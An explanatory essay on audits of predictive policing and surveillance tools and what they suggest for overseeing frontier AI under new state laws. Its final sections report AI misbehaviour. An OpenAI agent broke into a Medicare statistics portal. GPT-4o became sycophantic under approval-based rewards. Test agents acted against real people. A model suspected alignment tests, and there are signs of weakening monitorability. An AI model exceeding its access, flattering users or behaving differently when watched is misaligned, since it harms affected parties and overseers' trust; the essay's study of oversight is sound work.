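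In November, Chicago voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection technology, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city has since changed its plan for the trial. On 18 November, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Joanie Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

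Voters can know the evidence and still want the detectors back. Somebody who lives near frequent shootings may care more about an ambulance arriving sooner than about how many alerts police can confirm. But signing a new contract would not show how often an alert is real, which is what the inspectors asked. The city could at least use the trial to measure the effect on other emergency calls if it chose the districts at random. The October plan placed all six on the South and West Sides, so they were probably not chosen that way.

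Detroit is also looking at other suppliers. Its police chief asked for a nine-month, $2.06 million extension of the ShotSpotter contract to allow time to compare bids, according to *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026). He said ShotSpotter was the only product of its kind when the city started using it.

### Santa Cruz and the company behind PredPol

Santa Cruz, California, began using PredPol in 2011. Its police chief, Andy Mills, suspended the software in 2017, and in June 2020, a month after the murder of George Floyd, the council made Santa Cruz the first American city to ban predictive policing. KQED pointed out that Los Angeles had dropped the same company's software a few months earlier. The Santa Cruz council can still approve a tool if it finds that the tool is supported by peer-reviewed research and will not perpetuate bias. The police had not used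 PredPol for about three years, so the ban did not remove a tool they were using, but it made it harder for a later chief to bring the software back.

The company changed its name to Geolitica in March 2021 and presented itself as helping police manage patrols more broadly. In September 2023 Wired reported that SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was taking over some of its patents and customers, and that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. The Markup published its Plainfield test a few days after that report, so the test cannot have caused the sale.

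The number of cities using PredPol had more likely shrunk than grown since 2021, because most of the police forces that answered The Markup's questions had already stopped using the software. EFF, a digital rights group, put the number at around 38 in 2021 and thought it might have grown since.

SoundThinking bought HunchLab, the program in the Philadelphia trial, in 2018. It now also owns ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector, and much of what remained of PredPol. According to EFF, the company advertised forecasting as an add-on to ShotSpotter, with each product feeding the other. Gunshot alerts do not depend on where officers patrol, so they should cause less of a feedback loop than crimes that officers discover. But only neighbourhoods with microphones produce alerts, so a forecast trained on them would use data that shows more gunfire in those neighbourhoods and includes false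 alarms.

### The case for keeping forecasts

At the April 2019 hearing, Moore asked, "If not this, then what?" according to Courthouse News. Commissioner Dale Bonner compared the plan to revise the tools while still using them to repairing a car while driving it down the highway. Moore's question is still a good one, because officers without a forecast have to decide where to patrol, and the Baltimore simulations suggest that an ordinary map of past crime has many of the same faults as a forecast.

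Moore also credited the programmes with the lowest crime rates in years, according to the Los Angeles Times. The inspectors' figures cannot support that claim, because they had no comparison group. There is better evidence for the general practice of concentrating patrols on small areas. *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), the department's guide to its new approach, cites research reviews which found that such patrols deter crime. Jabri's study of PredPol boxes also suggests that they do. Supporters quoted in the Los Angeles Times' coverage of the University of Chicago forecasting study add that forecasts can work better if police use them to solve problems with residents.

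This evidence supports directing patrols to particular places. It gives less support to buying forecasting software, because no trial has shown that a commercial forecast prevents more crime than a good map. It does not support using lists of people.

### What replaced the Los Angeles programmes

Campaigners say little changed. The department announced "Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing" in the same month it dropped PredPol, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing* describes the programme as many elements of LASER, "renamed and reorganized". The Guardian reached a similar conclusion in Bhuiyan (2021), *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*. Entrenchment is the survival of a criticised practice under the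 same name or a different one. Readers can use the department's own guide to check how much of it occurred here.

The rules for choosing people improved most. The points system is gone, including the extra points for gang membership and for being questioned by an officer. Police in each area now look for people on parole, probation or similar supervision. In the guide's example, police in an area with a surge in car thefts would check on residents under supervision who have been convicted of car theft, not just arrested for it. Officers usually have legal grounds to check on someone under supervision.

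Other faults remain. Each area still decides which people deserve attention, including those convicted of any property crime "of significant concern to that command", although the inspectors had found that areas chose people in very different ways when left to decide for themselves. In 2019 the department told the inspectors it planned to let people find out that they were listed and appeal. Hackman and colleagues promise only that staff will check the parole, probation or warrant record if somebody contests an enforcement action based on it.

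The new patrol areas resemble the old ones. Analysts pick places where crime has risen over the past year. The guide recommends concentrating on one or two street segments of 500 to 1,000 feet, about the scale of a PredPol box. The guide also mentions "algorithm-generated density maps for property crimes" without naming the algorithm. Analysts still use Palantir, the software that produced the offender bulletins.

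For this mapping, Hackman and colleagues say the department will use "only" four kinds of data: the type of incident, its location, its date and time, and the day of the week. But the list also includes "any other necessary elements", such as suspect and vehicle information, so it does not limit the data very much.

The replacement falls furthest short of the inspectors' findings on measurement. The guide provides for quarterly reports, resident surveys and satellite tracking of officers, which would be an improvement if the logs are better than before. But the plan for measuring effectiveness includes a baseline but no comparison group, so the department could easily credit its patrols with a fall in crime that would have happened anyway. The unit that evaluates the strategy also belongs to the office that runs patrols.

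### What the European Union prohibits

No law against predicting crime applied to the American programmes in the table, but the European Union now has one. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess a person's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

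The ban applies to forecasts about people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that it does not cover forecasts about places, unless police use a place's score to rate the individuals connected with it. PredPol, the LASER zones and gunshot detectors would all be outside the ban.

Chicago's risk score comes closest to what the article describes, but the city's police could have argued that the article did not cover it. The score also predicted who would be a victim, which the article does not mention, and it was only one of ten criteria for at least one programme, so decisions there did not rest solely on it. The LASER list might have been exempt because the Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by humans, and the list was based on points added up under five such rules. A crude points list could therefore be legal where a carefully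 tested statistical model is not, even though the list may well treat people worse.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether regulators may also fine public bodies, including the police.

### Local bans and how police have kept to them

American cities have mostly acted through surveillance ordinances, which typically require council approval before police buy or use a technology. Some ordinances also ban particular tools. New Orleans banned predictive policing and face recognition in December 2020, then allowed face searches for violent crimes in 2022, with limits and reporting to the council. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private camera network had gone outside those limits for about two years by scanning faces in the street and sending alerts to officers'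 phones. The police had paused the alerts shortly before the report. A year earlier, the Post reported that police in San Francisco, which bans face recognition by its police, had asked other agencies at least five times to run face searches for them.

State laws have similar gaps. California and Illinois forbid sharing licence plate data with federal immigration authorities. Yet in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, written for the Associated Press, Tau and Burke (2025) found that some counties there reported looking up plates for the Border Patrol's parent agency.

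We know only about the cases that came to light, so they cannot show how often police obey the rules. In both cities, though, reporters found out before the council did. A ban on what a police force may own does little if officers can ask a neighbouring force or a private network for the result. Among the tools that cities or courts have acted against, only the Pasco County list ended with a police promise that a federal court can enforce.

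### Drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns

The US Border Patrol, which no city council supervises, runs the most ambitious recent programme. Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials and read thousands of pages of records to learn how it works. Cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, photograph passing cars. Software reads each number plate and stores it with the location, and an algorithm looks for unusual routes, such as a quick trip to the border region and back. Agents review the flagged cars and may tip off local police, who find a traffic offence and pull the driver over.

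In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio, Texas, stopped Alek Schott after an overnight business trip from Houston to a town near the border. They kept him by the road for over an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. They found cash from customers and arrested him, but nobody charged him. His employer estimates it spent $20,000 on legal fees.

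Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because the stated reason hides the real one. According to former officials, the agency proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where its cameras were. Its lawyers and staff also told local governments in Texas and Arizona to withhold records from the Associated Press. The agency says it uses the readers to disrupt criminal networks under strict policies, federal law and constitutional protections, and that it keeps the details secret for national security.

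Outsiders cannot tell how well the flagging works. One former agent said that 85 per cent of his stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. An official from another sector knew of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who stopped Schott remarked that nine times out of ten, "this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing. An inspector could find out by counting flags, stops and seizures, but only if the records link each stop to the flag that prompted it. In whisper stops, officers deliberately conceal that link. The Los Angeles inspectors could not tell which stops LASER had caused either, but that was because the records were poor.

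After the investigation, Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency asking for details, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). Funding has continued, with Congress allocating $450 million over four years to a grant programme that buys plate readers for local police, among other things. That is about a third more than it paid out in the previous four years.

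In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that the Border Patrol also uses people's financial activity to choose whom to stop. The units that do this are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. One of them examined the finances of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana. Local police stopped him for an obstructed number plate and charged him with drink-driving. Olson learned the real reason for the stop from a government document he received through discovery. Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* reproduces passages of the document, in which an agent wrote that law enforcement databases suggested financial patterns common in drug dealing.

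The passages Techdirt quotes describe an agent reviewing databases. They do not show how many people's records he searched or what software did, so they do not establish Techdirt's conclusion that the government is feeding bank records in bulk to an algorithm. 404 Media found teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, and the agency would not say whether others existed, according to Gizmodo.

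### British plans and new products

Britain is moving towards more forecasting. In August 2025, six months after Amnesty International UK called for a ban on such tools, the government announced a crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where offences such as knife crime are likely. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. The government committed an initial £4 million and plans to have the map fully operational by 2030. The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether official data can identify people likely to kill, in a project first named for homicide prediction and later given a more neutral name. The ministry describes the project as research only. The EU prohibition does not apply in Britain, and it would not prohibit a crime map if it did.

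Much of what companies now sell to police does not forecast crime. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, a tool that Palantir developed for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It maps people the agency may want to deport and gives each address a confidence score. An officer testified that a raid had started from an ELITE lead and that he did not know what evidence the tool's recommendations were based on. Chicago's commanders had a similar problem with their risk scores, but a mistaken address can send armed officers to the wrong home the same day.

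The Department of Homeland Security, which includes that agency and the Border Patrol, listed more than 200 uses of AI in January 2026, almost 40 per cent more than six months earlier, according to Tech Policy Press. Some were still in development.

*AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reports that local forces are buying software that searches video, sorts evidence and drafts reports from body camera recordings, while most states are still working out rules for it. Crime forecasts are based on police reports, so a systematic error in the drafts would pass into every tool trained on those reports. Since January 2026 California has required police to disclose when AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft, so an auditor there can at least compare the software's version with the one the officer signed.

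## How far the record applies to audits of advanced AI

Police forces that bought prediction tools used them for a few tasks, whereas each of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, serves thousands of organisations. A handful of large companies build these models, and three American states have passed laws that regulate those companies directly. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois act's yearly independent audits begin only in 2028.

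The main duties in all three apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. New York adopted the revenue test in an amendment that brought its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Each company has to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. No police tool comes close to these thresholds, so the comparison requires imagining similar duties applied to PredPol or Chicago's risk scores.

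### What an auditor can see

Researchers were arguing about access before any of these laws existed. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared algorithm audits with audits in finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make developers accountable, because an audit's effect depends so much on the institutions around it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal numbers, which helps an auditor search for inputs that make it misbehave. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as training data, documents and the developer's test results.

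The predictive policing audits mostly support the case for outside-the-box access. The inspectors in Los Angeles and Chicago made their main discoveries from paperwork and interviews, and could not have made them from the formulas. White-box access matters more for modern models than it did for PredPol, whose published formula anyone could work through by hand.

An auditor in Illinois may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. That would have helped in Chicago, where the inspectors had a right to see the city's files but not those of the institute that held the algorithm. The audited company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the audit report with the company's redactions.

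The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules would have kept PredPol's founders from acting as the official auditors of their own product. They would probably have allowed Edgeworth's audit of ShotSpotter. The main weakness of that audit was that it counted only the errors the vendor had accepted. The Illinois law has a similar weakness, because the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and with a framework the company wrote itself, so a company that set lenient limits and kept to them could pass.

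There is experimental evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Still, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says, Illinois's audit requirement goes significantly further than the California and New York laws, which require no audits.

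The California and Illinois laws protect certain employees who report dangers, but none of the three laws gives outside researchers a right of access or legal protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to pass each report to other companies whose models might have the same flaw. The legal protection would cover people like the reporter who found PredPol's forecasts by altering a web address. Police forces had to answer public records requests, but private AI companies do not, and all three states exempt the incident reports that companies send them from such requests.

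### New versions and records of use

Chicago went through six versions of its person-based model in seven years, and most went unevaluated. AI companies replace their models more often, but they can also retest them far more easily. RAND had to wait a year to see who was shot. A developer can put the same questions to an old model and a new one within days if it has kept the old one, which none of the three state laws requires.

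All three do require a new transparency report before a company releases a new model or a "substantially modified" one. In it, the company has to summarise its risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. Under such a rule, Chicago could have released its unevaluated versions with a truthful statement that no outsiders had tested them. That would at least have made the lack of outside testing public years earlier. But each company describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A company can also change what a system does without altering the model, for example by giving it new standing instructions or access to email.

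AI developers usually keep much better records than the police did. The Los Angeles department could not produce many of its own bulletins. OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for past misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the state laws do not require companies to log how people use their models, although New York's regulator may issue rules that add reporting duties.

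Even a complete log may show only what a chatbot told a doctor, while only the hospital knows what the doctor did next. The Los Angeles inspectors had similar trouble telling which stops the offender list had prompted. Chatbot logs also contain people's private conversations, so requiring companies to keep more of them creates a privacy problem that tracking police cars did not.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

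Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

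Information Age reconstructed what happened next from emails tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it internally.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later.
- The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

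Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). British police leaders took longer to disclose racial bias in their face searches. They had known about it for about 15 months before the Home Office published the test results.

On the known facts, none of the three American laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach. They limit "critical safety incidents" to those involving death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Biased face searches would not count either.

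If the breach had been reportable, New York and Illinois would have required a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Counting from 12 August, those deadlines would have fallen on 15 and 27 August, well before the email to Services Australia. But the deadlines start only when the company discovers an incident, and the longest part of the delay came before that. The report would also have gone to state officials, and the bodies to which California and Illinois let officials forward it do not include foreign governments. The public would see only anonymised totals in a yearly report. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

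Australia is considering a broader rule. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an official review that recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, with no mention of deaths or injuries. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to set up an AI safety regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans to introduce "significant penalties". A deadline for companies would not have shortened the nine days it took for the news to travel within the government. Shortening that delay requires a government contact point with staff who know what to do with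 such a report.

### Who can stop a model

The inspectors in Los Angeles and Chicago could only make recommendations. The new laws let state attorneys general go further and seek fines from a company that breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. None of the three laws lets officials halt a dangerous model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

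The new laws also don't provide for private lawsuits or local bans, both of which worked against police tools. Residents of Pasco County and Robert Williams in Detroit won enforceable promises by suing. New York and Illinois state that their acts create no right for individuals to sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines, though people can still sue under other laws. Cities such as Santa Cruz banned police tools. California now overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, but a city can still refuse to buy a model for its own use.

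Three federal proposals would go further: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December 2026.

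| Failure in the police record | Under duties like the state laws' | Under duties like the federal proposals' |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago used several versions that nobody had evaluated | The lack of outside testing would have become public | Government evaluators would probably have tested at least some versions |
| Los Angeles had conflicting logs of patrol time | Probably missed, with no duty to keep logs of use | Probably missed, because the police kept one of the logs |
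| Four forces used PredPol for drug crime, against the vendor's stated advice | The vendor would have had to publish the intended uses, but nobody would have checked its customers | Probably missed by a test before release |
| The Los Angeles chief kept PredPol after a critical review | Possible fines, but no power to stop its use | Possible order to block the tool, if the regulator judged it dangerous |

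Most failures in police tools appeared only after officers started using the tools, so approval before release would have missed those failures. Evaluators working inside a company would be closer to inspectors general, but they would still see little of what its customers did.

A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, faster than Los Angeles dropped any of its programmes. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

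### Training on approval and on model-written text

Today's models can also shape the data that later versions learn from. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. An inspector who checks a crime forecast against records that the forecast helped create can be falsely reassured in the same way.

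User ratings are like the incidents that patrols discover, because a company gets ratings only for answers that its model gave. But the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed for patrol records would not be enough here. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of flattering answers and 70 per cent of frank ones, and the model flatters them nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 rated answers, flattering ones get 720 approvals and frank ones get 70. Correcting for how often each kind of answer appeared removes most of that gap but still leaves 80 per cent against 70, so training would continue to favour flattery. This error remains because the ratings measure approval rather than truth, much as patrol records are skewed if officers notice more crime on one street than on another. A developer needs a separate measure, such as expert checks of whether the answers are true.

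The patrol analogy is weaker for exploration. An officer can't patrol two areas at once, but a developer can, with little effort, have its model answer the same question many times and compare the answers. A developer can also return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did.

A second loop arises when models learn from text that other models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each model on the output of the one before. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and the later models became much worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the outcome depends on whether developers keep the original data. In the simple linear model they analysed, if each generation learns only from the previous one's output, the error after n generations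 is n times the error of the first. If developers instead add each generation's output to everything that came before, generation k adds only 1/k² of the first error. The total can therefore never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first error. After ten generations, the error is ten times as large in one case and about 1.55 times in the other.

Human-written text plays much the same role in AI training data as crime reports from the public played in police forecasting data. The police data mixed those reports with incidents that officers discovered themselves. Training data has a similar problem because web pages rarely indicate whether a person or a model wrote them, so developers can't easily tell how much of their data comes from outside the feedback loop.

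### General-purpose models that act on their own

PredPol made one kind of forecast, so an auditor could count how many came true. A general-purpose model has no single error rate. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 1 per cent of email summaries and 20 per cent of answers about drug doses. If 95 per cent of its work is summaries, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

At a hospital where half the work concerns doses, the same model is wrong 10.5 per cent of the time. An audit of the developer can't settle whether the hospital should use the model. The record of predictive policing audits is therefore a better guide to auditing a particular use, such as a hospital's, than to auditing the model as a whole.

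Police tools also had no effect until an officer acted on them. Plainfield's police ignored almost all of their forecasts, so even very bad ones would have done little harm. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal didn't need a person to carry out its plan. When a system can act, an auditor has to check what it can reach and who can interrupt it, as well as whether its answers are right.

An audit of advanced AI can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls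 on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

### Models that recognise a test

A modern AI model may detect that it is being tested, which PredPol's software could not do. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

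Good test results are harder to interpret when the model suspected a test, even if there is no proof that the suspicion improved its behaviour. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the tests represent ordinary use, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them and might have behaved differently otherwise, only the other 40 are informative, and the limit rises to about 7 per cent. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without saying so. But if it often suspects a test during ordinary work too, the results are more representative than they appear. An auditor could check this with logs of real use.

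Developers can also monitor models while people use them, often by having a second model read the first one's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how this oversight could become harder in *Loss of Oversight*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Missing records hampered the Los Angeles inspectors, but even complete records may no longer reliably show an auditor of advanced AI why the system acted as it did.

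### Too simple and too political?

A sceptic could argue that we can learn little about advanced AI from police tools. PredPol's formula fits on one line, and nobody worried that it would deceive its makers. Many of the failures were ordinary bad administration, such as lost bulletins and patrol cars that sat in a station car park. Elections, budgets and protests then decided which tools survived, and people's views of the police strongly influenced those decisions. On this view, a regulator would learn more from aviation or medicine, where officials license complex products and can withdraw them.

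Sceptics are largely right that advanced AI differs technically from predictive policing software. The policing audits do not prepare an auditor for a model that recognises a test, and the urn model describes the training of a chatbot only loosely. AI companies also have far better records than the police and can repeat their tests, so Los Angeles's inability to measure the effect of a simple formula does not show that nobody will be able to measure the effect of a complicated one.

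The argument against applying the record to advanced AI is weaker for administrative failures. Chicago's police did not know who was using the risk scores, and commanders misunderstood what a score meant. A more capable model does not make such mistakes less likely, and a hospital or welfare office that buys one may be no better organised than a police department. Politics will also affect AI oversight, since legislators decide whether a regulator can stop a model.

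No public body in the United States had to approve PredPol before police used it, and none has to approve a frontier model now, so predictive policing is a better example than aviation or medicine. If Congress passes a law like the MONITOR Act, regulators will have more to learn from aviation and medicine about approving models, though the predictive policing record will still be relevant to how customers use them.
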